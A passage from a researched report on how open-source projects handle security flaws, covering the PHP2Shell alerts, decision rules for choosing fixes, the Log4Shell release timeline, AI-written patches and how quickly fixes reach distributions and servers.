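The warnings were themselves disruptive. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that banks in Japan did the same. By the next day the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded.

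In *I want my Wednesday back*, Lucas Luitjes (2026), a freelance developer and security consultant, objected to security vendors who had told everyone to fix the flaw within 15 minutes. He still called it critical and wanted people to fix it as soon as possible. The best public exploit he could find worked in a test setup, but against a real website an attacker would have to guess details that outsiders normally cannot see. He estimated that this would take about 50,000 attempts for one site. At an optimistic ten seconds each, that comes to almost six days of conspicuous traffic, and on a busy site the attacker would have to repeat many of the attempts.

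Some of the evidence for attacks did prove unreliable. Dusch found that several exploit screenshots on social media came from specially modified copies of PHP. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had hit a European agency. In late October the security writer Adrian Sanabria knew of break-ins on decoy servers but of no real victims, and as far as he could tell, none of the public exploits worked. SC Media UK gave its report a similar headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

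The warnings may still have been right, even though there are no known victims. Calif had shown that the attack worked on PHP's default settings with one common type of web server. There were fewer victims because many owners updated, took their sites down or relied on firewall rules that Cloudflare and others had prepared in advance. Whittaker, who had expected mass hacks, credits the embargo and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

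The luck may also have been temporary. On October 23 the security firm CYFIRMA reported that a group it linked to North Korea was slowly scanning 216 servers, some belonging to banks and government agencies, though the firm had confirmed no mass compromise. On November 4 Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that attackers were hitting servers with a new exploit that chained flaws. On December 3 Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

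The two sides mostly disagree about hours. Luitjes's estimate supports a deadline of a day or two for most busy websites, and nobody has made a good case for waiting a week. He also conceded that small sites with standard settings, no protection against automated traffic and a visible version number could be much easier to attack. The owners of such sites had the most reason to hurry and are the least likely to have an administrator on duty on a Wednesday, so a better warning would have singled them out.

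### Four causes of the delay

The Foundation blamed how the team made decisions and its lack of resources, but its own account also includes two other causes: nobody knew of a working attack, and the problem was hard to solve.

The fix probably stalled mainly because the team had no working attack. On August 11, 2026, the code had not changed and every candidate fix still had drawbacks, but the team now had a working exploit, and the repair became its first priority. It is harder to tell how much the decision rule mattered in those ten weeks. The Foundation wrote in October that the team had "since" begun to change its process, but did not date the change. If the team was still working by consensus in August, consensus did not prevent fast work once everybody saw the same danger. The rule does harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as it was in 2024.

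PHP is short of experts' time as well as experts. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that PHP has one full-time employee, while Barnes writes that the Foundation pays the developers who wrote the fix to work full time. Both can be true, because contractors are not employees, and Daubois describes the security team as volunteers and Foundation contractors. The developer who noticed the problem in 2024 was already under contract, so the Foundation was paying at least one person who understood the flaw, but that person had other work to do.

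However quickly a project agrees on a design, the difficulty of the problem limits how fast it can be fixed. Developers working full time, and eventually through weekends, took 68 days to complete the repair, which changed 390 files. If they had given it a fifth of their time, as they might have for a flaw with no known attack, it would have taken about 340 days. So even a team that agreed at once in 2024 could easily have needed most of a year.

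### What the numbers favor

In a simple model, seven members consider one proposed fix, and each accepts it with probability *p*, independently of the others. Consensus requires all seven to accept, which happens with probability *p*^7, while a majority requires at least four. If *p* is 0.8, the chance that the fix is accepted is 21% under consensus and 97% under majority rule.

| Chance that each member accepts | All seven accept | At least four accept |
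|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 99.7% |
| 0.98 | 87% | almost 100% |

The numbers are illustrative, since PHP's team may not have seven members, and they may not be equally likely to agree. But the table shows why a fix that nearly everyone likes can still fail under consensus. If a working exploit raises each member's chance of accepting the fix from 0.8 to 0.98, consensus succeeds 87% of the time under the same rules.

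PHP's team had to choose among several fixes, which makes agreement even less likely. Suppose there are three fixes, and each of the seven members rejects the one whose drawbacks worry them most and can live with the other two. If each member is equally likely to reject any of the three, the chance that at least one fix is acceptable to everyone is only 17%. Under majority rule, at least two of the three always pass, because it takes four rejections to defeat one fix and eight to defeat two, and the seven members reject only one each.

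The majority then has to choose among the remaining fixes, and voting on two at a time can produce a cycle. Suppose three members rank the fixes A, B, C from best to worst; two rank them B, C, A; and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by five votes to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. A team that voted this way could keep reopening the question, much as PHP's did under consensus. It can avoid this by asking each member which fixes they could accept and choosing the one that the fewest members reject.

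All of these figures assume that members decide independently. In practice they read the same evidence, and on a small team most of them may follow the one person who knows the code best. If all seven always follow an expert who accepts with probability 0.8, the fix passes 80% of the time under either rule, rather than 21% under one and 97% under the other. If each discussion were also independent of the last, a team that reconsidered the same fix once a month under consensus would approve it within a year 94% of the time. PHP's team returned to the question repeatedly without settling it, which suggests that the same people raised the same objections each time. In that case more meetings would not have helped. But real teams can change a proposal to meet an objection, and consensus works best when they do.

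### When a lone objector is right

By the same arithmetic, consensus works better if the proposed fix is bad. Suppose the fix contains a hidden mistake that each of seven reviewers has a 20% chance of noticing. At least one notices in 79% of cases, and under consensus that person can stop the release. Four or more notice in only 3% of cases, so a simple majority vote would nearly always let the mistake through.

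However, a reviewer who has found a real mistake can usually prove it. Red Hat and Canonical did so with OpenSSL's patch in June 2014 without needing a veto. A team gives up little by using majority rule if it has to answer every technical objection before it votes. A veto still helps when a reviewer's well-founded suspicion is hard to prove in time, or when colleagues are too rushed to listen.

The 2024 dispute was different. Everyone on PHP's team could see that one fix would break websites and that another would help attackers knock them offline. Judging by the Foundation's account, members disagreed about which harm was worse, and no test can settle that. An objector in such a dispute knows nothing the others don't, so a veto does little to protect users. It does protect members from blame if the choice goes wrong, which may be why a worried team is reluctant to give it up.

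### How far PHP has moved to majority decisions

When the Foundation published its account on October 21, the security team had begun changing its process to let a majority decide and to encourage members to compromise. The Foundation described this work as ongoing, and no finished rule seems to have been announced by early December. PHP has not yet shown that the team can settle a hard trade-off without an exploit forcing the decision.

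The Foundation also expects that a serious flaw whose fix is stuck on hard trade-offs "would now reach the PHP Foundation leadership much sooner". That should help with staffing, because the Foundation's leaders can free developers from other work. It is less clear whether they could settle a disagreement over the fix, since the security team runs separately from the Foundation.

A majority rule may also not be enough. In 2024, PHP's team shipped nothing for as long as no fix had unanimous support, and nobody had to vote for that outcome or defend it. The same can happen under majority rule if no one calls a vote. To prevent this, the team could respond to each confirmed flaw by setting a date for a vote on every option, including "leave it unfixed for now".

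## Writing, testing and releasing a fix

After a team agrees on an approach, one member writes the fix. Several more steps follow before anybody can install it, and these can take longer than the writing. Volunteers do most of this work in public, so attackers may be able to read the fix before users can get it.

### The steps and how long they take

A second person reviews the patch, looking for ways around it and for anything it breaks. Automated tests then run the patched program. If they pass, a maintainer merges the patch into the project's main code and builds a release candidate, a complete trial version that becomes the release if nobody finds a problem with it. The release manager signs the files with a cryptographic key so that anyone who downloads them can check that they are genuine. The project then uploads the files and publishes an advisory.

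How long a fix takes to write depends on the flaw. OpenSSL corrected its faulty patch within 80 minutes in June 2014, while the kernel's developers needed nine days for Copy Fail and PHP's needed 68 days for PHP2Shell. The later steps are more predictable. Apache projects normally vote on a release candidate for 72 hours, and Lucas Holt needs a few hours to release a version of MidnightBSD.

Old tools can make these steps much slower. A small Apache team maintains Log4j, a library that Java programs use to log what they do. In his blog post *Lessons from Log4Shell*, Piotr Karwasz, who now chairs the team, describes how it made releases in December 2021. Maintainers built releases on their own computers and signed them by hand. A full build took hours, and if a test failed late in the process, they had to start again. Only two people knew how to make a release, Karwasz said in his 2025 FOSDEM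 talk, *What if Log4Shell were to happen today*.

Unreliable tests were part of the problem. As late as September 2023, 30% to 40% of Log4j's test runs failed spuriously, according to the slides for Karwasz's talk *What if Log4Shell were to happen today?* At a failure rate of 35%, a maintainer needs an average of 1/(1 − 0.35), or about 1.5, runs to get a pass. After each failure, someone also has to work out whether the patch caused it. A year later, the team had cut the failure rate to 8% and the whole build to about 30 minutes, and any member of the managing committee could start a release.

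Review is harder to speed up. Log4j's team is working toward a rule that someone other than the author must review every change, but only two active maintainers do most of the work. If one of them is on holiday, the other may have nobody to check an urgent fix.

### Log4Shell

On November 24, 2021, Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba, emailed Apache about a flaw in Log4j. If a program logged text that a stranger had sent it, the stranger could make the program download and run code. The flaw, soon called Log4Shell, later received the highest possible severity score, 10.0.

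The maintainers had accepted the feature behind it from a contributor in 2013. In 2014 somebody reported the dangerous behavior, but the team classified it as a feature and added a setting to turn it off.

This account comes mostly from the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up to study major security incidents. Apache told the board that it had wanted to fix the flaw as quickly as possible and had considered an embargo impractical because so many organizations used Log4j. The people working on the fix were volunteers, including Gary Gregory, who had a full-time job at another software company, according to BloombergQuint's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*. The flaw was reported the day before Thanksgiving, and most of the team lived in the United States.

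| Date | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2021 | Chen reports the flaw | 0 |
| November 29 and 30 | Two proposed changes appear in public | 5 and 6 |
| December 1 | First known use of the flaw | 7 |
| December 5 | Maintainers merge the fix | 11 |
| December 6 | First release candidate | 12 |
| December 9 | A security company posts about the flaw; Apache hurries the release | 15 |
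| December 10 | Apache publishes its advisory | 16 |
| December 14 | Apache discloses a gap in the fix, which version 2.16.0 addresses | 20 |
| December 18 | Another flaw, fixed in 2.17.0 | 24 |
| December 28 | Another flaw, fixed in 2.17.1 | 34 |

Anyone could read the fix, and some of the maintainers' discussion of it, for at least nine days before the release. The attempts of December 1 and 2 looked like tests of Chen's demonstration, and the board found no other use of the flaw before December 9. That day the Chinese company BoundaryX used the messaging service WeChat to post a partly blacked-out screenshot of an exploit. The post included an analysis of the release candidate, so the board thought it reasonable to suppose that BoundaryX or someone connected to it had discovered the flaw there, but could not confirm this.

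Apache's volunteers had opened the usual 72-hour vote on a release candidate on December 7. On December 9 Chen warned them about the WeChat post, and reports of attacks appeared on Twitter. The candidate also turned out to have a problem, so the team built a second one and gave its members seven hours to vote. Seven members voted. The Apache Software Foundation (2021) archive dates the files for version 2.15.0 to 23:46 that night, and the public advisory, *CVE-2021-44228* (Goers, 2021), followed at 09:23 UTC the next morning.

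Attackers and researchers were already searching the internet for vulnerable machines. One company saw a surge in scanning less than two hours after the flaw became public. Five days later Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts per second.

The fix in 2.15.0 did not protect programs with certain non-default settings. Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j CVEs* at first described the remaining danger as denial of service, in which an attacker stops a program from working, and Apache's team rated it 3.7 out of 10. Outside researchers then found ways to run code through the same gap, and the team raised the score to 9.0, as Apache Software Foundation's *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* records. Administrators who had read the first rating and decided to wait had good reason to feel misled. The team also withdrew several workarounds it had recommended, because they left some routes open.

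The remaining December flaws were less serious. Version 2.17.0 stopped attackers from crashing programs that had certain settings. Version 2.17.1 fixed a flaw that attackers could use only if they could already change Log4j's configuration file. Christian Grobmeier, another maintainer, said in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that many people had suddenly started looking at the code, and that several of the fixes were unrelated to Log4Shell.

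### What haste cost and what it saved

The dates don't support blaming the gap in 2.15.0 on the seven-hour vote. The maintainers had proposed the fix by November 30 and merged it on December 5, before anyone was in a hurry. Testers then had two days with the first candidate and did not report the gap. A second 72-hour vote would have ended on December 12, and testers might well have missed the gap again. Outside experts found it within days of the advisory because by then they knew where to look.

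Haste probably did more damage to the first severity rating and the workarounds, which people wrote and published under pressure. The rush was also hard on the maintainers. "Some of us stopped sleeping", Grobmeier recalled in GitHub's *Inside the breach that broke the internet*, and compared the work to patching a leaking water bag and then finding another hole.

Users had to update up to four times in less than three weeks. The board thought the extra flaws contributed to "patching fatigue". Version 2.15.0 was also larger than necessary because the Apache Software Foundation included bug fixes and minor enhancements. For people on the older Java 7, the foundation published version 2.12.2 with only the two security fixes. Administrators can install a release like that with less testing because less has changed.

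A rough calculation shows how much exposure waiting would have added. Suppose 100 servers run Log4j, version 2.15.0 protects 95 of them, and the other five need version 2.16.0, released four days later. Suppose also that everyone installs each release at once. With the early release, five servers are exposed for four more days, or 20 server-days. If the team had waited for a complete fix, all 100 would have been exposed for those four days, or 400 server-days.

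The early release does worse if people update once and then stop. If the owners of half of those five servers never install version 2.16.0, those machines add 2.5 server-days of exposure every day, but the early release still takes 152 days to lose its advantage of 380 server-days. PHP's incomplete fix of October 2026 had the same advantage over waiting.

The calculation assumes that attackers already know of the flaw. If they don't, an incomplete fix can show them where to look before the flaw is fully closed. A team whose flaw is still secret can therefore take a few more days to test. Log4j's team had that chance before December 9, but it was testing in public, so every extra day also gave outsiders more time to understand the fix.

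A project can test a fix privately with little effort by sending it to the people who reported the flaw. They are well qualified to try to get past the fix, and testing with them doesn't reveal the flaw to anyone new. Before releasing 2.17.0, the team sent a trial version to everyone who had reported the flaw it fixed, and all who tested it confirmed that the fix worked. Ralph Goers then called a vote that would stay open only as long as members needed to check the release.

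### Fixing the next Log4Shell in a week

Karwasz, who joined the project after the crisis, has worked out how the team could halve its time.

| Step | Log4j in 2021 | Target for next time |
|---|---|---|
| Write, review and merge the patch | 11 days | 3 days |
| Prepare a release candidate | 2 days | 1 hour |
| Vote | 72 hours for the first candidate, 7 for the second | 24 hours |
| Fix visible to the public before release | 9 days | 1 day |
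| Report to release | 15 days | 7 days |

Much of the time saved comes from doing steps in parallel. Apache projects may hold shorter votes, but every member of the managing committee must know in advance that one is coming. Karwasz allows 72 hours for that notice because members live all over the world. If the patch takes three days, a team that then holds an ordinary three-day vote finishes on day six. If it instead finishes the patch, gives three days' notice and holds a one-day vote, it finishes on day seven. If it gives notice on the day the report arrives, the notice period runs while members write the patch, and the team can hold a one-day vote and finish on day four.

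Other steps can overlap too. While the author is still coding, the team can request a CVE number, draft the advisory and start reviewing the code. Projects that depend on Log4j can run their own tests on the release candidate during the vote. Signing has to wait for the final files, and voting has to wait for a candidate.

Karwasz also wants the team to propose a "fallback" patch on day one that removes the dangerous feature. Members can then suggest something better, but if they have not agreed on an alternative by day five or six, the team releases the fallback. This would have helped in 2021, when the team first tried to restrict the feature and then removed most of it anyway in version 2.16.0. But users who rely on the feature would lose it with little warning, and some flaws, like PHP2Shell, have no single feature to remove.

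The plan also keeps the patch in a private code archive until shortly before release, an option the team did not know it had in 2021. The Apache Software Foundation still generally recommends reviewing fixes in public but hiding their security purpose, ideally by mixing them into a general cleanup. It accepts fully private work when the risk of a leak is unusually high, and a shorter public vote for events like Log4Shell. But it warns that a change appearing just before a release can alert observers.

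Some Apache developers dislike hiding the purpose of security fixes. One who works on the foundation's web server, and signs as Joe, complained that the rule requires people to lie about their changes even for trivial flaws. He also pointed out that a component of the server has its own releases, which sometimes fixed flaws months before the main server did, so the component's users had the fix but couldn't learn why they needed it. He proposed hiding the purpose of critical fixes only and labeling the rest. That seems right for minor flaws, because attackers rarely bother with them and a label helps users decide when to update.

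The review board suggested that projects that write fixes in public may need to issue warnings at the same time as the code, so that attackers do not get a head start. For Log4j, this would have meant an advisory on November 29, before there was a release to install. Administrators could have switched off the feature, though some of the workarounds available at the time later proved insufficient. For a flaw so easy to exploit, keeping the patch private for a few days looks safer than publishing it early, with or without a warning.

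### Choosing a release date

Some projects release on fixed dates, some announce a security release in advance, and others release continuously. If a project releases at regular intervals and finishes its fixes at random times, a finished fix waits half an interval on average.

| Schedule | Example | Average wait for a finished fix | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
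| Every eight weeks | curl's normal releases | 28 days | Few updates, with known dates | A long time to spot fixes already in public code |
| Monthly | Microsoft's Windows updates | about 15 days | A known day to have staff ready | Many fixes to study on a known day |
| About weekly | The Linux kernel's stable releases | 3 to 4 days | Fixes soon after developers accept them | Public fixes that many users have not yet received |
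| Announced in advance | PHP in November 2026 | Length of the notice, often 1 to 7 days | Time to get staff and systems ready | A hint that there is something to find |

Microsoft publishes most Windows fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. This suits a company with secret source code, because it can keep a finished fix private until then. An open-source project that copies the schedule has to hold its patches back or leave them visible to the public until the release, as Mozilla did with the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. Fixed dates also need an exception for emergencies, such as curl's early release in October 2026.

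Linux developers add fixes to the main kernel and copy them into the stable versions, which usually come out about once a week after a short review. Users who install every release get each fix quickly and do not have to judge which ones matter. But people on a distribution's older kernel have to wait for a backport, as they did with Copy Fail.

Frequent releases also create more chances for an update to go wrong. If each update had a 1% chance of breaking something on a given server, an owner who installed 12 a year would have an 11% chance of at least one failure, and an owner who installed 52 would have a 41% chance. However, weekly updates are smaller than monthly ones. If the risk depends on the number of changes, and the project makes the same changes either way, the yearly risk is about the same on both schedules. Owners who update weekly also have fewer changes to search when something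 breaks.

Advance notice of a fix helps administrators most when they must find the affected software before they can update it. In October 2022 OpenSSL gave a week's public notice of a release that would fix a critical flaw. The developers had lowered the flaw's rating to high by the time they published the release on November 1, but the notice was still useful to administrators who had spent the week locating their copies of OpenSSL.

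Giving a week's notice of a fix is riskier now that a hint can be enough to find a flaw, as Chainguard's search of PHP showed. In November 2026 PHP's team gave one day's notice, which let administrators in every time zone plan the next day's work and left attackers far less time to search. It probably makes sense for most volunteer projects to release minor fixes on a regular schedule, and to release fixes promptly, with a day's notice, for the few flaws that let a stranger take over a machine.

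### Patches written by AI

AI could shorten the first step by writing the patch. The largest public test so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, which ended in August 2025. In the final, programs from seven teams had to find and repair flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules and the systems.

Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The programs worked through 53 tasks over about 143 hours, and the organizers scored 48. The scored tasks used 24 real open-source projects, including curl and Log4j, and contained 63 known flaws. The organizers had written most of these flaws so that the repairs could not be in a model's training data.

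In the competition, a patch earned three to six points and proof that a flaw existed earned one or two, because the organizers wanted points to reflect how much time a submission would save developers. The points for a patch fell by up to half over the time allowed. The organizers ran each patch against every team's attack inputs, so a team could not succeed by blocking only the example it had found. They also checked the patches by hand after the competition. These checks matter because a "plausible" patch, one that stops the known crash and passes the project's tests, may still be wrong (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

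DARPA reported that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, at an average of 45 minutes per patch. The patches covered 68% of all the flaws and 80% of those found. No single team matched these totals, but models have improved a great deal since. Finalists had to publish their systems as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's own account, so volunteer projects can try them.

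The competition was easier for AI than an ordinary project would be, because the final used software already set up for large-scale automated testing, which many small projects lack. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes a later benchmark, built on the competition's Java flaws, that gives each AI system even more help, including a working demonstration of the flaw and scripts that test whether the program still functions. Repairs like PHP's are a different kind of problem because they require a choice between different harms to users, which no test script can make.

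The scoring was also forgiving. A system whose submissions were right only half the time lost about 6% of its points. A maintainer would lose more, because somebody has to examine every wrong patch. Suppose that writing a fix by hand takes *w* hours, that checking an AI's patch takes *r* hours, and that the patch is right with probability *p*. If it is wrong, the maintainer writes the fix by hand after all. The expected time is then

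*r* + (1 − *p*) × *w*

Checking AI patches until one is right takes less time on average than writing the fix by hand only if *r* < *p* × *w*, where *r* is the time to check one patch, *p* is the share of patches that are right, and *w* is the time to write the fix. If a fix takes six hours to write and half of the AI's patches are right, checking each one must take less than three hours. If only one in five is right, it must take less than 72 minutes. The formula leaves out the worst case, in which the maintainer accepts a wrong patch and users believe they are safe.

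### How well people check them

Log4Shell shows that experienced reviewers can miss a gap in a fix. Researchers know less about how well people review patches written by AI. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), Iannone, Camporese and colleagues had 111 master's students and 14 professionals judge repairs for four real vulnerabilities. For each one, participants saw a patch by GPT-4o and another by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which compiled and passed the relevant tests. They rated the patches, chose one and explained why. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a human had written one patch and an AI the other, and let them change their choice.

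Besides correctness, participants preferred patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw, kept the program's existing functions and looked easy to install. Most ignored the information about who wrote each patch, but some switched to the one they believed a human had written, and a few admitted that this was why. This bias matters less for security than the preference for clear explanations, because language models write fluent explanations whether or not the code is right. A reviewer who relies on those explanations could confidently approve a bad patch. The study did not test this, because the researchers measured preferences and not whether participants caught mistakes.

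It also gives little evidence of how long a proper review takes. Participants had at most 75 minutes in total, or less than 19 minutes per vulnerability, and saw only the affected parts of the code. There seem to be no good measurements of how long maintainers spend reviewing AI-written security patches in real projects. This gap matters because review time determines whether the patches save any work.

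*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that a few weaknesses recur in the security patches that AI agents submit to projects. One is path traversal, the type of flaw in cohttp, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. The study did not compare these patches with human ones, so people may make the same mistakes as often. It also found that maintainers often judge such patches on code quality and on how completely the submitter has tested them, whereas the usual benchmarks mainly measure whether the code works.

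Old models are a less likely explanation for the mostly poor patches that curl received from Anthropic's scanning service in November 2026. But most of those patches were for ordinary bugs, and one batch from one service can't show how well the best models repair serious flaws. Aniszczyk and colleagues recommend that people who report a flaw include a patch wherever possible, but they also want maintainers to get access to the tools, and time to learn them and evaluate the results. Not all developers can afford heavy use of AI, and a team can accidentally spend its whole budget on one task.

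Even a perfect patch on the first day would have saved Log4j's team only five or six of its 15 days. The rest went to review, changes, building the release and voting, and the team could shorten much of that without AI. A project with little time may gain more from using a model to attack its finished patch than from using one to write the patch. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues, models built exploits from published fixes. Such models could also search a private release candidate for a way around the repair, and a successful attack would reveal the gap before release. If the model found nothing, the team would still need a human reviewer, since the models in those experiments often failed.

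## Getting the fix installed

Most people get PHP from a distribution, a ready-made container image or a hosting provider. After the PHP project releases a fix, each of these suppliers still has to build and publish its own new version, so the fix can reach one machine within a day and another months later.

### One fix on its way down

A flaw in the part of PHP that exchanges structured messages with other programs became public on May 7, 2026, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-6722* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database. The flaw might have let a remote attacker run code on a server. The later dates come from Debian's *DSA 6256-1* (2026), a second Debian notice (2026), TuxCare's *Fix CVE(s)* (2026), Ubuntu's *USN-8336-1* (2026), Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7262* and Ubuntu's *USN-8513-1* (2026).

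| Who shipped the fix | PHP version | Date in 2026 | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian, current stable edition | 8.4 | May 8 | 1 |
| Debian, long-term support | 7.4 | May 16 | 9 |
| TuxCare, which sells fixes for retired software | 5.6 | May 21 | 14 |
| Ubuntu, four supported editions | 8.1, 8.3, 8.4, 8.5 | May 28 | 21 |
| Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 (related flaw, fixed in the same PHP release) | not stated | June 2 | 26 |
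| Ubuntu 16.04 | 7.0 | July 6 | 60 |

The GCVE record lists no known attacks, so none of these suppliers faced an emergency, but they still released the same repair two months apart. The package numbers suggest one reason. Debian's stable edition adopts PHP's new release within the 8.4 series, and it did so again in July, a day after the date *CVE-2026-7260* (Oracle, 2026) gives for the next batch of flaws. Ubuntu keeps the exact version each edition started with, such as 8.3.6, and backports every fix to it. Its May update covered nine flaws, of which seven affected all four editions, one affected two and one affected a single edition. That made 31 combinations of flaw and edition to repair or check.

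Retired versions need the most work because the code has changed since. PHP's original fix made two matching changes, but TuxCare applied only the first to PHP 5.6. That version keeps two kinds of data in a list where newer versions keep one kind, so copying the second change would have corrupted the list. TuxCare's engineers judged that the first change closes the hole by itself, which the PHP project had not assessed for them.

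### How Debian issues an update

Debian's packagers are volunteers, and the process usually begins with a bug report. In one report in the Debian mailing-list archive, about earlier PHP flaws, the sender set the severity to "grave", copied in the security team, listed three CVE numbers and asked the packager to name them in the change log. The packager or the security team then prepares a corrected package for each affected edition, and an advisory follows. Debian's *DSA 6406-1* (2026), the notice for the July flaws, contains little more than the CVE numbers, one sentence on what an attacker could do, and the fixed version.

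The team puts the new package in a separate security archive. Debian's tracker page for *CVE-2026-7260* shows that, for Debian 12, the main archive still offered a vulnerable PHP 8.2.32 while the security archive had a fixed 8.2.36. An administrator who copies only the main archive to an internal server can therefore remain vulnerable even when installing updates every day.

After about three years, Debian's security team passes an edition to the long-term support group, a mix of volunteers and paid contractors. This group also has trouble triaging reports. In a June discussion about the rising number of reports, Sylvain Beucler, who sorts CVEs for the group, asked projects to send one notice per release because the group usually acts on releases. He said he did not need ten notices for a release that Debian doesn't package (quoted in Stanley, 2026).

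### Containers, hosting firms and nested libraries

A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Updating the machine it runs on does not change the image, so somebody has to build a new image and restart the service from it.

Jadin (2026) reports in *Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* that Reclaim Hosting, which runs websites for schools and universities, patched its shared and managed hosting within a day of the PHP emergency release. Containers took longer. Reclaim's container supplier had new images ready on October 22, and Reclaim asked customers to switch to them by October 27. On November 5 its staff were still replacing containers for customers who had not switched. About 34 schools were on an old platform, and Reclaim had to move them to a new one before it could give them a supported version of PHP. Jadin attributes the differences to how much old PHP each platform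 still had.

A fix takes longer still to arrive when the vulnerable library is inside other libraries, because each project in the chain may have to publish its own release. After Log4Shell, James Wetter and Nicky Ringland of Google reported in *Understanding the Impact of Apache Log4j Vulnerability* (2021) that more than 35,000 Java packages were affected. In over 80% of them, Log4j was more than one level down, and in most it was five levels down. If five projects in a row each take a week to adopt the previous project's release and publish their own, the last one ships the fix after five weeks.

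Some programs contain their own copy of the vulnerable code, and their makers may not notice that the original has changed. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study by Nappa and colleagues of applications that shared flawed code. Their patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days.

### How fast owners update

The best early measurement followed the announcement of Heartbleed in April 2014. Durumeric and colleagues began scanning within 48 hours, covering the million most popular websites and a 1% sample of all internet addresses. They sent each server a malformed but harmless request that only vulnerable versions of OpenSSL answered, so they could test for the flaw itself instead of relying on version numbers.

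In the first scan, two days after disclosure, 11% of the popular encrypted sites were vulnerable. An estimated 24% to 55% had been vulnerable at disclosure, so between half and four fifths of those had already patched. The vulnerable share halved every one to two days during those first two days, then took about a month to halve. Progress nearly stopped after two weeks, and 3% of the sites were still vulnerable almost two months after disclosure.

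No single patching rate fits those numbers. Owners seem to fall into two groups, one that patches right away and one that hardly patches at all. Publishing a fix a day sooner gives the first group an extra day of protection if attackers already know of the flaw, but it does almost nothing for the second group.

Many owners also patched their sites but did not replace their encryption keys. *Effective Delayed Patching for Transient Malware Control on Networks* (2025) notes that administrators had to replace the keys and revoke the old certificates as well as patch, because attackers could have stolen the keys. Of the sites that Durumeric and colleagues found vulnerable in their first scan, 73% patched but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced their certificates, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate gave no protection against anyone who had stolen it.

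Vulnerable copies of Log4j are taking longer to disappear. *State of Log4j Vulnerabilities* (2023), by Veracode, a company that checks software for flaws, covers 38,278 applications that used the library in late 2023. Two years after Log4Shell, 2.8% still ran a version with that flaw. The study's often-quoted headline figure of 38% consists mostly of applications on Log4j 1.2, which the team retired in 2015 and which has other flaws. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to survive for a decade or longer, and 2.8% after two years is compatible with that.

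Commercial software has the same problem with jQuery, a library for web pages. The security company Black Duck assessed 936 commercial codebases for its 2024 report, and more than a third contained two jQuery flaws that had been public since 2020. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) concludes from this that flaws can persist downstream for about five years, but the dates support only three to four. A vulnerable library in a codebase also does not always leave the finished product open to attack.

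Measurements from 2026 cover narrower populations. *Aftershock* (2026) follows fixes from the main Linux kernel into Android. For each combination of a flaw and one of Android's monthly kernel branches, it measures the time from the public fix to the patched branch. It found 719 patched combinations, but the branch had been observably vulnerable in only 201 of them. For those 201, the median delay was 21.5 days, the mean 32.4 and the maximum 94.7. These figures leave out combinations that nobody had patched, so overall delays are longer. Most of the delay arose between Google's own Android kernel and its Pixel phones. Google controlled both ends of that step, so the delay can't be blamed on volunteers or on poor communication between strangers.

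In *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, the internet-scanning company Censys reports that about 94,000 WordPress sites, or 30% of those it scanned, ran a current patch of PHP. The most common version, on over 20% of sites, was 7.4, which PHP's developers stopped supporting in November 2022.

That scan probably overstates the danger. A fully patched Ubuntu 24.04 server still runs a package numbered 8.3.6, and Debian's long-term support group patches PHP 7.4 without changing its main version number. A scanner that reads only that number counts both as outdated. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, which the company set up in October, also sorts servers by the version they report. Researchers studying Heartbleed avoided this problem by testing servers for the flaw itself, but nobody should do that to strangers' servers when the test could crash them.

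### Automatic updates

Automatic updates remove the owner's delay but not the supplier's. Ubuntu installs security updates automatically by default, so for many of its users the 21 days in May were almost entirely packaging time.

Automation can also fail without anyone noticing. On October 21, *Critical PHP vulnerabilities CVE-2026-109618 / CVE-2026-109619* (2026), a running log by CloudLinux, which supplies software to web hosts, warned that some fixed packages were available before the data that marked them as security fixes. Machines set to install only security updates would skip them. Administrators also had to restart PHP after updating, because a running program keeps using the old code in memory.

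A faulty update can reach every user at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent one to its customers' Windows machines and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million machines.

Suppliers can limit such damage by updating a small share of machines first and waiting for complaints. The wait leaves everyone else exposed, and it is worthwhile if

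*q* × *B* > *a* × *d* × *H*

where *q* is the chance that an update breaks machines, *B* the cost of one broken machine, *a* the daily chance that attackers get into an unpatched machine, *d* the wait in days, and *H* the cost of one such break-in. If one update in 1,000 is bad and a break-in costs ten times as much as a breakdown, a one-day wait pays only while *a* is below one in 10,000 per day. Most flaws are far below that. A flaw like React2Shell, which attackers tried within hours, may well be above it, and a wait of an hour or two then makes more sense than a day. The formula assumes that the first machines reveal the fault in time. It also leaves out the danger of malicious releases, which leads some teams to hold back new versions for several days on purpose.

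### Firewall rules as a stopgap

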